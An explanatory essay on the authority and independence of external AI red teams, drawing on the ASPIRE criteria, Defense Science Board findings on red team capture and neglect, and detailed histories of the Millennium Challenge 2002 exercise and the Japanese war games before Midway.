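# Authority and independence of external AI red teams

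## What an external red team is and what its independence consists of

An external red team is a group of people who attack or probe an AI system to find its failures and who do not work for the company that builds it, the developer. They might try to get a chatbot to write instructions for a cyberattack, or look for a way around the filters that should stop it. Developers use these teams before and after releasing a model, and people outside the company read the results as evidence of how safe the model is. The developer usually decides what the team may see, how long it has and what it may publish. Readers need to know those terms before putting much weight on a finding, and even more so when a team has published nothing.

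### Military and security origins

The US military helped to popularise red teaming during the Cold War, according to WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026), which relies on the World Economic Forum for the history. Commanders designated "enemy" teams to expose weaknesses in plans and defences before a real adversary could. Officers at the Naval War College took the Soviet side in war games, and Rosenberg's *Being “Red”* examines the difficulties of that role. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes a political-military "Cold War Game" that staff at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, played in the mid-1950s. The practice is older than the name, and the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) traces it to war games between the world wars.

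In military exercises, the unit or staff that plays the enemy is called the opposing force. A control group, or white cell, runs the exercise, sets its rules and decides what each action achieved, a task called adjudication. In free play, the opposing force chooses its own actions and may win.

Computer security adopted the idea. An annex to an earlier report by the same board, *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001), grouped red teaming with vulnerability assessments and vulnerability evaluations as ways of checking military networks. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) separates red teaming from penetration testing, in which authorised testers mimic real attacks to get past the security features of an application or network. It defines red teaming more broadly, as any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour that serves to improve defences. The current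 military sense is broader still. *Maximize Your Returns*, an article from the US Army War College, also includes "alternative analysis", in which the team argues for a different reading of the facts without attacking anything.

With AI models the term "red team" became looser again. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) contrasts red teaming with ordinary evaluation, which measures a system against expectations written down beforehand. A red team looks for flaws, including ones nobody expected, and may use unconventional tactics. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) asked the US standards agency NIST to define the different types of red teaming, because practitioners were using one term for many distinct techniques. The request was somewhat urgent because a presidential order of October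 2023 had directed developers of high-risk models to disclose their red-teaming results, and without a clear definition a company could comply with a very light test.

### Red teams, evaluators and auditors

An evaluator is an outside body that measures a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. It can do this by red teaming, for example, or by asking the model a fixed set of questions and counting the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Unlike a red team, an auditor therefore needs a claim or standard to check against.

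Suppose a developer says its filter stops requests for help with biological weapons. A red team tries to get such a request through, changing its approach after each failure. An evaluator might measure how many of 500 prepared requests get through. An auditor would ask whether the filter runs on every product the company sells, whether the test behind the statement took place as described, and whether managers acted on the failures it found. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist for the most capable AI systems. Most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer, and specialised safety evaluation probably employed a few hundred people in total.

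Testers also differ in their relation to the developer. Internal testers are its employees and know the system best, but managers with a release date to meet can narrow their scope or press them to sign off early. Contracted testers work for another organisation under an agreement with the developer, and often get access to a model before its release. Unaffiliated testers need nobody's approval to publish, but they see less because they have only public access. They also risk a ban or a lawsuit unless they are covered by a safe harbour, which is a promise or law that protects researchers who test a system in good faith. Embedded evaluators, a more recent type, are outsiders who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

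Unaffiliated testing is not new either. The Defense Science Board observed that the US missile defence programme had received a good deal of "free red teaming" from critics. It cited two examples: MIT professor Theodore Postol analysed photographic and other evidence of how Patriot missiles had performed in the 1991 Gulf War, and a 2000 report by the Union of Concerned Scientists described how an attacker could defeat the planned national system.

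### Authority and independence

Discussions of outside testing tend to conflate a red team's authority with its independence. Its authority covers what it may do and what actions its work triggers, while its independence is about whose goodwill its members depend on.

A red team's authority starts with its mandate, which covers what questions the team may pursue, what methods it may use, and who gave it permission. A narrow mandate can make a system look better than it is. Fazelpour and colleagues give the example of a model that appears non-discriminatory only because nobody asked the team to look for discrimination. Authority also depends on access, since a team can test only the parts of a system it can reach, and on choice of method. Ee and colleagues want outside testers to have real authority over both the methods and the scope of the test.

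The tested party or its superiors can still override a team with all of this by changing the rules, the result or the report. The standard example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise. Control over publication is a separate power, and it comes in degrees. A developer may be allowed only to redact specified information, such as a recipe or a trade secret, from a report that appears anyway, or it may have editorial control and decide what the report concludes and whether it appears. The last element of authority is consequence, or what somebody must do once the team has found a serious flaw. There may be no required response, or somebody may have to reply in writing or delay the release.

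Independence depends on who selects the team, who pays it, who employs its members and who decides whether to invite it back. Pay attracts the most attention. Brundage and colleagues hold that it should never depend on the result, but add that this rule is not enough, because a tester may still expect future work or access to depend on a friendly report. Access matters a great deal in AI because even a charity that takes no money from a developer needs its permission to test the next model before release, and may lose that permission if it becomes unwelcome. Under a rule of thumb in financial auditing, a client who supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees may threaten its independence. AI evaluators would struggle to stay under such a limit because so few companies build the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a regulator's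 fund and an industry levy, but recommend none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work.

A red team can easily have authority without independence, or the reverse. A university group with its own grant and a public chatbot account is independent but has almost no authority. It can publish, but it cannot see the unreleased model, and nobody has to answer it. An internal safety team that can stop a release has great authority but little independence. People who praise a test as "independent", or complain that it was not, often don't say which of the two properties they mean.

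### The ASPIRE criteria

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to say what outside testing of AI requires. It defines external scrutiny as red teaming, auditing and research by people outside the developer, and sets out six requirements for it under the acronym ASPIRE.

- Access covers the model itself, earlier and less restricted versions of it, background information and the ability to train it further.
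- Searching attitude means that testers try to discover unknown problems and do not stop at a checklist. Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions limits only while regulators were testing them, and a developer could prepare for a fixed AI test in a similar way.
- Proportionality means more scrutiny for models that are more capable, more novel or more widely used.
- Independence means that the developer gives up some control over the process.
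- Resources are time, money and computing power. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had six months of evaluation before release, and the paper recommends at least six months of outside scrutiny for models at that level.
- Expertise has to cover many fields, and in some of them, such as biological weapons, only a few government bodies may have it.

Anderljung and colleagues treat independence as requiring the developer to give up some control over four decisions: the selection and pay of the testers, the scope and methods of the test, access, and what happens to the results. Only the first concerns independence in the narrow sense used above, while the other three concern authority. Grouping them makes sense because a developer can use any of the four to steer the outcome, and whoever controls access can in effect veto the whole exercise. But independence and authority need different remedies,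 because outside funding does not broaden what a team is allowed to test, and a contract that guarantees publication does not stop the team from worrying about whether it will be invited back.

The requirements can also conflict. Ee and colleagues, who built on ASPIRE, noted that a developer that supplies testers with money and computing power gains influence over them, and suggested that governments pay instead. ASPIRE says that results should inform decisions about training and release, but it specifies no finding that would have to stop either. There were few AI cases to draw on in 2023, and ASPIRE argues largely by analogy with Enron's auditors, Volkswagen and the rushed certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

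### Two ways to fail

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, asked a task force to find out how the Defense Department could get more value from its red teams. The board's chairman called the department's record with them "mixed at best". The task force counted three kinds of group as red teams: surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates who attack an organisation's assumptions, and boards of experienced outsiders who offer independent judgement.

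The task force's list of typical red team failures includes not taking the assignment seriously and leaking, but two others matter most here. A red team may lose its independence and be "captured" by the bureaucracy, sometimes because it tries to guess what the sponsor wants to hear. It may also be so far removed from decision makers that they ignore it. The task force remarked that a team with too little contact with "blue", the side it is challenging, becomes one more critic on the sidelines, and that the department already had plenty of those for free.

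Measures that protect a red team from capture tend to lead to its neglect, and vice versa. A team with its own budget, offices and staff, kept away from the engineers, has little reason to please them. But it also knows less about the design, tends to hear of decisions after the money is committed, and raises objections that the engineers can dismiss as uninformed. If the team moves into the engineers' building, its criticism becomes sharper and better timed, but its members come to depend on the engineers' goodwill and learn which criticisms are unwelcome. The task force described the job as managing a trade-off between independence and interaction.

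Red teams in missile defence met both difficulties. Some had almost no contact with the blue team and worked out what countermeasures an enemy might build; their work tended to have little effect on the programme. Others studied the weaknesses of the American system, which required a constant exchange of detailed information, and the task force had the impression that this had been hard to achieve and sustain. In a third scheme, groups of about six young officers and civilian engineers, with no classified information about the system, designed countermeasures from commercial parts and often built them. Several of these worked well enough to demonstrate in flight tests, but the task force could not tell whether the scheme had much influence on missile defence.

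The Navy's programme to protect its ballistic missile submarines had done better. The Navy started it in the early 1970s to find weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit, and it was still running three decades later. Its red team had access to the details of the submarines, stable funding and freedom to criticise. It answered to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's management chain and could order corrections. The team could therefore work closely with the engineers without depending on their managers. The task force calls this kind of backing "top cover", meaning support from high enough up that a team can raise unwelcome issues and have them seriously considered, though not necessarily accepted.

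The task force drew this evidence from briefings and its members' own service on red teams, and did not count how many teams of each kind had succeeded. The submarine programme lasted a long time, but that is an imperfect sign that it found what it should have. The arrangement also depends on somebody above the tested programme. The chief executive of an AI company normally answers for both the model and its safety testing, so the nearest equivalent would be a committee of the board or a regulator.

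External AI red teams also differ from the Pentagon's in their audience. The Pentagon's red teams served the organisation that set them up, and the task force treated leaks to outsiders as a failure that destroys the confidence of decision makers. An external AI red team usually has a second audience, people who cannot inspect the model and have to judge it by what the team publishes, so confidentiality leaves them with less information.

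### What blocked findings do to a clean report

An example with invented numbers can illustrate the loss. Suppose that a new model has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, that a red team would find the flaw 70% of the time, and that the team never reports a flaw that is not there. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the flaw, and the team finds it in 140 of them and misses it in 60. A reader who knows that the team has tested a model, and has seen no adverse finding, must then judge how likely the flaw is.

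| Adverse findings that the developer blocks | Models with no published finding | Of these, models with the flaw | Chance of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 60 | about 7% |
| Half | 930 | 130 | about 14% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

If every finding is published, a reader who sees none can lower the estimated chance of a flaw from 20% to about 7%. If the developer blocks half the findings, the estimate falls only to about 14%. If it blocks all of them, the reader learns nothing from the test, however skilled the team was.

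If a flaw has a prior probability *p* of existing, the team detects an existing flaw with probability *d*, and a share *b* of findings is blocked from publication, then the probability that the flaw exists when no finding is published is *p*(1 − *d*(1 − *b*)) / (1 − *pd*(1 − *b*)). Detection and publication affect this result only through the product *d*(1 − *b*), so for the reader, blocking half of the findings has the same effect as halving the team's detection rate.

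The table assumes that blocked flaws stay in the model. If the developer instead repaired each flaw it kept quiet about, only the 60 missed flaws would remain, and the true chance would be about 6%. That would be a benefit of private testing, but an outsider can't tell whether a developer has repaired the flaws or only kept them quiet.

A developer that keeps the right to suppress a report gives up about half of the reassurance that a clean result could have offered, even if it never uses that right. A reader who thinks the developer is equally likely to block every finding or none also arrives at about 14%.

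## Millennium Challenge 2002: a red team overruled during the exercise

From 24 July to 15 August 2002, US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters in charge of experiments involving all the armed services, ran Millennium Challenge 2002, a simulated war in the Persian Gulf. The exercise cost $250 million and involved some 13,500 people at 17 simulation sites and nine sites with live troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the enemy forces and destroyed much of the American fleet in the first few days. The control group then put most of the ships back and gradually took over his forces.

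For two decades the public knew Van Riper's account mainly from interviews. His own report, dated three days before the exercise ended, stayed secret until the Pentagon released part of it in 2024. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper described each restriction on his team and estimated how badly it would distort the results. Zenko (2015) points out in *Millennium Challenge* that Van Riper was not a neutral witness, because he had thought the ideas under test dangerous before the exercise began. He also had no access to American information during the exercise. His account of control's orders is better supported than his account of the American staff's performance, because he quotes control's messages with their dates and times.

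### The ideas under test and the promise of free play

Congress had required the command to run field experiments "under realistic conditions", according to the National Research Council's *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004). The main idea under test was "rapid decisive operations", which meant winning in weeks a campaign that would otherwise take months. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* lists several supporting concepts, and three of them matter here:

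- Effects-based operations combined military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure. Commanders were supposed to predict how the enemy would react to each step.
- Operational net assessment was a database and a method of analysis that treated the enemy as a system, so that a staff could work out what would follow if it pushed on one part.
- The standing joint force headquarters was a permanent team of 55 specialists who could join a commander at the start of a crisis, so that he did not have to build a staff from nothing.

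General William Kernan, the head of the command, and Major General Dean Cash, its director of experiments, described these ideas to reporters in September 2002 (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Effects-based operations and operational net assessment both depend on a staff being able to predict what an opponent will do, so a fair test of them needs an opponent who makes his own choices. A standing headquarters is mainly a way to organise people, so a commander can learn a good deal about it even against a predictable enemy.

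Van Riper read the planning documents before the exercise and found that they described its purpose in different ways. One directive referred to a plan to "demonstrate and assess" rapid decisive operations. The analysis plan defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, but did not include rejecting it.

He also had a grievance from Unified Vision 2001, an exercise the same command had run the year before. He had played a landlocked regional power with 21 ballistic missiles buried deep underground. Control told him that the Americans had destroyed all 21, although their commander had never known where they were. The planners had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated effects-based operations. Van Riper complained that this was untrue and, by Zenko's account, was promised that the next exercise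 would be honest and allow free play.

According to *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015), independent analysts had studied smaller trials of the concepts and recommended scrapping them, and the command replaced those analysts with its own. Anderson and Dilegge both belonged to the Defense Adaptive Red Team, a Pentagon group that supported Millennium Challenge, so they write as participants.

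Kernan personally chose Van Riper to lead the opposing force, and later said he wanted him because Van Riper was controversial. On 18 July, six days before the start, Kernan told reporters that the exercise would be free play and that the opposing force "has the ability to win here". The quotation appears in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), a blog post that reproduces much of an August 2002 *Army Times* article.

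### Limits in place before the first shot

The scenario was set in 2007. Van Riper played a major general who held the south of a Gulf state and was largely outside its government's control. His team of 90 faced an American (Blue) team of 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Blue had to secure the shipping lanes, eliminate the general's chemical and biological weapons and end his side's hopes of dominating the region.

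The two sides got their weapons on different terms. Red had to document every capability it wanted, and Van Riper thought the standard of proof was high. Blue received several systems that the Pentagon did not expect to own by 2007, including an airborne laser. It also fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have possessed, even if the first 50 of a new type had arrived a year early. Van Riper concluded that nobody should draw any lesson from Blue's apparent success in missile defence.

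Anonymous readers of the Fabius Maximus blog have alleged the opposite, that Van Riper invented units and put missiles on fishing boats too small to carry them. The blog's author asked for documentation and received none.

Control also started the war with the American fleet already in the Gulf. Red had planned to lay mines and fire missiles from unidentified merchant ships during the 17 days before the exercise opened. Control refused, saying Blue could not adjust its orders in that time. Once play began, Red asked to shoot down a tanker aircraft and an airliner carrying American troops. Control refused both requests. For the airliner, it said the computer processing Blue's deployment had too little memory to stop and recalculate.

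Red also could not begin any significant attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, when it could only respond to Blue. Control said that it had too few people to staff Blue's side and run the simulation around the clock. The rule kept Red from launching surprise attacks for half of every day, including at night, when a weaker force has good reason to attack.

Some of the simulations were also linked to real military systems being used elsewhere, so red could use its ballistic missiles only at set times of day. Van Riper complained that keeping to a timetable made red easier to anticipate, when anticipating the enemy was one of the skills being tested. He didn't suggest that anyone had designed these limits to protect the concepts.

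### The strike on the fleet

Blue sent the southern general eight demands with a deadline of 27 July. Red tried to open talks twice and failed both times. On 26 July Red rehearsed an air attack over its own territory with about two-thirds of the aircraft it meant to use, and Blue did not react. Early the next morning a second group of American amphibious ships passed through the straits. The United States had recently announced a policy of pre-emptive war, and Van Riper decided his general's only option was to strike first.

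Van Riper's forces had kept their plans off the radio. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers signalled to aircraft with lights. Missiles fired from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence together overwhelmed the fleet's defences. Van Riper told Zenko that the attack was over in "five, maybe ten minutes", and Bell admitted that the opposing force had sunk his navy. Van Riper listed small boats among several assets that had "minimal effects" over the exercise as a whole, although swarms of explosive speedboats feature heavily in many retellings.

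An American intelligence summary of 15 July had noted that red was training to time surface- and air-launched missiles to reach a valuable US ship almost simultaneously. The staff had this information but did not foresee the strike. Cash told reporters that operational net assessment had "obviously" failed. He added that the organisers, who could see both sides, had watched it fail before red struck, and that Bell had sensed what was coming but his staff had not.

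### Four ships or nineteen

Control ruled that the attack had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Zenko writes that 19 ships were sunk, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. So does Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the *Washington Post* article that accompanied the release of Van Riper's report. Other accounts give the number as 16.

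Most of the gap comes from counting at different moments. The high figures describe the strike before control ruled on it, while the figure of four describes the fleet used to continue the exercise after control had "refloated" the rest. Van Riper called control's number "re-engineered" because control had worked backwards from the minimum fleet Blue needed to continue, rather than estimating what the missiles would have done.

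Van Riper's table compares control's ruling on each ship with the judgement of a retired naval officer who had 30 years in surface warfare and had commanded a unit that taught sailors damage control. The officer's list of losses was longer than control's and included both major warships and four amphibious ships. The table also distinguishes ships destroyed from ships out of action, and calling them all sunk hides that difference. The figure of 16 may have a separate origin, since OODA Loop, relaying a report from the newsletter *Inside the Pentagon*, gives 16 as the size of the fleet that Van Riper attacked.

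The simulation had faults, and some of them favoured Red. After the strike, the staff discovered that Blue's defensive missiles had been unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, came off his list of losses.

Kernan described two further problems. Live ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to the same positions, so the fleet was close to shore when it would normally have stayed over the horizon. The staff had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because they kept attacking civilian traffic. The naval officer's correction did not address the fleet's position, and it addressed the defences only for air-launched missiles. Nobody can say with confidence how many ships a real attack of this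 kind would have sunk. But control did not reach its figure of four by correcting for these faults, so they do not make that figure more credible.

### Control takes over the red force

The attack threatened the rest of the programme. Paratroopers and Marines in the United States were waiting to carry out live landings, and without a fleet they would have no support. Kernan ordered control to restore the ships, and later told Zenko that he didn't have much choice. Zenko and Jones describe a single restoration, but Anderson and Dilegge say that control rebuilt Blue's force several times, each time removing some of red's capabilities, until Blue could hold its own.

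Control then changed the rules for night operations. A message on the afternoon of 28 July barred Red from moving its ships or attacking with submarines at night, although Red could engage Blue if it detected movement. A new message at 3:40 a.m. on 29 July allowed both sides to move, but only Blue could start a fight on land. Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night, but this contradicts the 29 July message. The command conceded in its final report that the changes had caused confusion and might have given Blue an advantage.

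The larger change, also on 29 July, was that the exercise director, Air Force Brigadier General Jim Smith, began sending orders straight to red's chief of staff, George Utter. Utter was a retired Army colonel and a full-time employee of Joint Forces Command, where Smith was his boss. That morning Van Riper found that Utter had assembled the red staff and was giving them instructions that contradicted his own. Van Riper told the *Army Times* that he stepped down to spare Utter the choice between his commander in the exercise and his employer. He told his team to follow Utter's orders and stayed on as an adviser.

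Smith's stated reason was that Blue had "not set conditions" for its landings, which in ordinary use means that an attacker has not yet weakened the defences enough to go ashore safely. Control then weakened Red's defences from the inside. A message that afternoon told Red's missile units to "illuminate", or switch on their radars, which would show Blue where they were. Red was to "absorb" the Blue strikes that followed. Control would turn off any surviving batteries in a second phase, during a two-hour period that night. Another message that evening said Blue was "up against a real world event" and discussed which air defence site to shut down so that the transport aircraft could pass.

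Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported that the general in charge of the exercise's air forces had praised stealth aircraft for breaking the enemy's air defence system. Any strikes after the afternoon of 29 July were against batteries that exercise control had ordered to reveal themselves and allow themselves to be hit.

Van Riper announced the same day that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if American troops invaded the mainland. Smith refused to allow it because it did not fit the "persona" that the organisers had written for the red general. Van Riper replied in his report that the persona he had used, developed by the command's own experimentation directorate, clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons in those circumstances. Utter, now acting as red commander, asked again on 1 August. Control answered that the exercise was classified only as secret, and that blue's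 response would require a higher classification. Two days later blue's senior mentor, the adviser who was Van Riper's counterpart, took control of where red's chemical weapons were located.

Kernan later gave reporters a different explanation. He said real commanders would have waited for a persistent chemical to disperse or landed somewhere else. The exercise could do neither, because the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours and there was no other training area to use. That is a reasonable ground for keeping chemicals off the landing zones, but it doesn't explain why the red team was given a different reason each time it asked.

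By 5 August Blue's planners had concluded that they could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands. Control told red to script a surrender on two of them, leaving Blue to plan for the other two. Van Riper offered three possible explanations: the designers had made red too strong, the simulation had left red with more troops than it should have had, or operational net assessment had failed to show Blue where to concentrate its attacks. The surrender allowed planning to continue but ended the chance to find out which explanation was right.

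Blue wanted to kill or capture the Red general. Red placed him in the simulation on 1 August for Blue to find, but Blue's surveillance did not. From 5 August, a script supplied his location each day until he died on 9 August, as scheduled.

Van Riper did not treat every restriction as equally serious. The estimates in the table are his own.

| Date | What control did | Estimated effect on the assessment of the concepts |
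|---|---|---|
| Before 24 July | Let American forces deploy without interference | Moderate |
| From 24 July | Barred red from starting attacks at night | Significant |
| 28 and 29 July | Rewrote the night rules | Minimal |
| From 29 July | Gave orders to red in place of its commander | Very significant |
| 29 July to 3 August | Refused chemical weapons and took over their location | Significant |
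| 5 August | Scripted a surrender on two islands | Moderate |
| 5 to 9 August | Scripted the red general's location | Very significant |

He did not much mind the rewriting of the night rules, which mostly took up his staff's time, but he thought nobody should use the results of night fighting as evidence. His main objection for most of the exercise was that Blue had no independent opponent. He wrote that the result had been "preordained" from at least 31 July.

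### The command's defence

Kernan denied that the exercise was rigged, telling reporters that the command had not preconceived anything, but he admitted that he regretted using the words "free play". His deputy, Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, denied that "the books were cooked", according to the Taipei Times (2002). The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) said it was disputed whether the game had been scripted, and noted that Japanese umpires had cancelled the sinking of carriers in a game before the Battle of Midway.

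The practical part of the defence is strong. The United States was at war in Afghanistan, and the services had lent troops, ships and aircraft for short periods. The corps headquarters that had trained for 18 months to lead Blue left for Afghanistan in June, and its replacement had less than two weeks' notice. Kernan had about 17 days for everything. If he had accepted the loss of the fleet, the live troops would have had no operation to join. Zenko, who thought Van Riper's specific criticisms "devastating", still told Jones that a command with this assignment would naturally refloat ships if it had to.

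Kernan's argument about method is weaker. He said that Van Riper had treated Millennium Challenge as an exercise when it was an experiment, which requires more interference from the organisers. A Pentagon news story had already called it an experiment in July (Garamone, 2002, *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*). But that label supports Van Riper. Anderson and Dilegge cite the Naval War College's distinction between an exercise, which rehearses procedures with real forces or staff, and an experiment, which tests a hypothesis by a repeatable method. Scripting need not spoil a rehearsal, but organisers who fix the result of an experiment cannot learn from it whether the hypothesis is true.

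Cash instead distinguished between an opposing force, which fights the other side in the field, and a red team, which attacks the concept itself from the day somebody starts writing it down. He said Van Riper had confused the two. Cash also said that he wanted his concepts to fail so that his staff could find out why. On that view, a surprise attack that the new intelligence method did not predict was the sort of result he wanted, whether he called the people who produced it a red team or an opposing force.

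Kernan had one better argument, which concerned a raid that control forced on Blue before conditions were right. He said the organisers cared less about whether the commander won than about how fast he could gather intelligence, decide and pass orders down. A scripted enemy does little harm to that kind of test, because video links and shared planning software can work or break down regardless of who chooses the enemy's moves. Van Riper partly agreed. He said he had been unable to observe the services' technical initiatives, and that the exercise had perhaps helped develop some procedures that support the concepts.

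### Overriding play and overriding a finding

Exercise controllers can override play by changing what happens next, for example by restoring a ship or forbidding a weapon. Overriding a finding means changing or discarding what the exercise revealed about the thing being tested. Both happened in Millennium Challenge, though not always together.

On 5 August Blue bombed a site where Red stored chemical weapons. Control ruled that the bombs had destroyed everything and caused no casualties, so the exercise went on undisturbed. Despite this ruling, Kernan and Cash told reporters that what appears to be the same strike was a serious mistake. They said that in reality it would have spread the chemicals and killed civilians, and that operational net assessment had given no warning.

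At a review on 1 August, Bell spoke at length about the plan for a raid on a terrorist group, and presented it as evidence that operational net assessment could identify a few people whose removal would make a large attack unnecessary. Van Riper reported that Blue's staff had been given the information by a special operations cell within the control group, not by the operational net assessment database, and that somebody later "reverse-engineered" a link to the database. A second raid also depended on a script, which brought its targets together in one place. In September Cash told reporters about a decision that closely resembles the first raid, and credited it to operational net assessment and effects-based thinking.

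Invented numbers can show why that matters. Suppose a reader thinks that operational net assessment is equally likely to work or not, and that Blue would win a free game 80% of the time if it works and 40% if it doesn't. A Blue win then raises the reader's estimate that the method works from 50% to about 67%, and a loss lowers it to 25%. If control ensures that Blue wins either way, the win is not evidence about the method, and the estimate should stay at 50%. A reader who doesn't know about the script will still raise it to 67%.

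The same reasoning supports a restart if the organisers record the first outcome as a result and do not present the outcome of a scripted run as a second, better one. Refloating the ships was consistent with both conditions. Anderson and Dilegge say that the control group promised the red team it would include the earlier runs in the analysis, but broke that promise. They blame the way the exercise was organised. The staff who had developed the concepts supervised the control group, the red team and the Blue team, and then wrote the analysis.

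It is less clear how much success the command claimed. Anderson and Dilegge write that its deputy commander, the post Mayer held, declared three concepts "validated", while Zenko says officials said the same of all 11 major concepts. A retired colonel who liked the ideas complained to the *Army Times*, in remarks Slate repeats, that the command was suggesting that it had validated them and that it was "time to pay for them".

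Kernan was more careful by 17 September. He said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward and that the other two, effects-based operations and operational net assessment, needed more work. He still expected effects-based operations to become American doctrine. He and Van Riper were therefore closer than their quarrel suggests on the two unready concepts, which depended most on an enemy free to act as it chose. It is unclear whether Van Riper's complaint influenced Kernan's position.

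In the summary of its 752-page final report, the command called Millennium Challenge a "major milestone" and the most realistic assessment of the concepts so far. Jones found that the report rated the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". But the command also acknowledged in the report that control had constrained red until "the end state was scripted", and that the script had "ensured a blue team operational victory". This admission is the most important evidence in the dispute because it comes from the organisation that had denied rigging the game. It supports Van Riper's account of the ending, though not every detail of his complaint. The report became public in 2010 according to Zenko, or 2012 according to Jones.

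### Resignation and a secret report

Van Riper had wide freedom to plan the opening attack, but he had no power to protect its result. He was free to resign as commander and to write a report on what had happened. His resignation did not halt the exercise, however, because Utter was already passing on the director's orders. Van Riper also had no say in what the command would tell Congress or the press. He gave six copies of his report to senior leaders of the command and, according to Zenko, never received a response.

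He could not publish the report either, because he had classified it as secret and its release then depended on the organisations it criticised. He suggested that officials could easily remove the few sensitive passages. Kernan said that most of the report would probably become public in time, but that releasing anything before he had briefed the Secretary of Defense would be unprofessional.

Before the exercise ended, Van Riper e-mailed several colleagues about his concerns because he did not want the command to use his name to support a failed concept, as he believed it had after Unified Vision. Somebody passed the e-mail to the *Army Times*, which published the story on 16 August, the day after the exercise finished. It helped that Van Riper was a retired three-star general with a reputation for bluntness, and that he had less to lose than Utter, who worked for the command.

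The leak also let some good come of the affair. Bell called the defeat a "eureka" moment for red teaming, and estimated that he later set up at least 20 red teams in Europe and Korea. But the leak could not replace the report, which contained the rulings, the messages and the ship table. Jones requested the report in 2013 while working at the National Security Archive, a research group that seeks the release of government records. Five government bodies reviewed the request, and the answer took 11 years (National Security Archive, 2024). Van Riper told Jones that officials could have released the report with the same redactions the day after he wrote it.

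## Umpires and attackers at Midway and in the US Fleet Problems

In May 1942, Japanese naval officers held a war game to rehearse their attack on Midway, an American island base in the Pacific. Like the organisers of Millennium Challenge decades later, they put a sunken ship back into play. Between the world wars, the US Navy tested its ideas against live opponents in large annual exercises called Fleet Problems. Both navies relied on umpires to rule on what an attack had achieved, but they gave the job to different people and treated unwelcome rulings differently.

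### The Japanese games of May 1942

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, held the games aboard the battleship *Yamato* from 1 to 4 May. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, ran them and was chief umpire, according to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). Ugaki was therefore judging a plan that his commander and staff had produced.

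The Japanese war games before Midway were one-sided. A speaker at the Hoover Institution said the Japanese officers played out their own operation on the table and then asked whether anything could go wrong, whereas students at the US Naval War College in Newport took both sides and learned to outthink an enemy.

In the best-known incident, American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers while the carriers' own aircraft were away raiding the island. Lieutenant Commander Okumiya, one of the umpires, threw dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which sank only the *Kaga*. The *Kaga* then reappeared in the next part of the games, which covered the invasion of New Caledonia and Fiji. Okumiya told this story in a book he wrote with Mitsuo Fuchida, the commander of the *Akagi*'s air group.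 *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on the blog Naval Wargames, reproduces the passage, which adds that other rulings on air combat were changed in the same way, always in Japan's favour.

Nearly everything known about the incident comes from that book, published nine years later, and no records of the games survive. The Naval War College Museum's curator, Rob Doane, treats Fuchida as the only eyewitness and gives good reasons to distrust him. Fuchida wrongly claimed that Japanese aircraft were minutes from launching when American dive bombers struck at Midway and that he attended the Japanese surrender. But Okumiya, who threw the dice himself, also supported the account. Both men may have had a motive to exaggerate, since Naval Wargames suggests they were shifting blame for the defeat from Yamamoto and themselves to Ugaki.

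In a more damning version, the officer who played the Americans ambushed the Japanese carriers, much as the real American fleet did in June, and an umpire ruled his moves "impossible". This version appears in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*, an overview of the battle. Naval Wargames traced a similar story in *Shattered Sword*, a modern history by Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, to a 1946 pamphlet by a former Japanese officer who got it second-hand and named no source. Fuchida and Okumiya don't mention the episode, although it would have supported their case better than the dice. The claim that the Midway game forecast the battle correctly and an umpire disallowed the forecast rests mainly on this weak evidence.

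### Ugaki's reasons

Ugaki had a sound technical reason to reduce the hits. Bombers flying level at high altitude rarely hit a moving ship, and in the real battle B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and all of them missed. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006), who then headed the war gaming department at the US Naval War College, called the umpires "perfectly justified". Rubel thought they were stopping a freak dice roll from deciding a game about what ships and aircraft could do.

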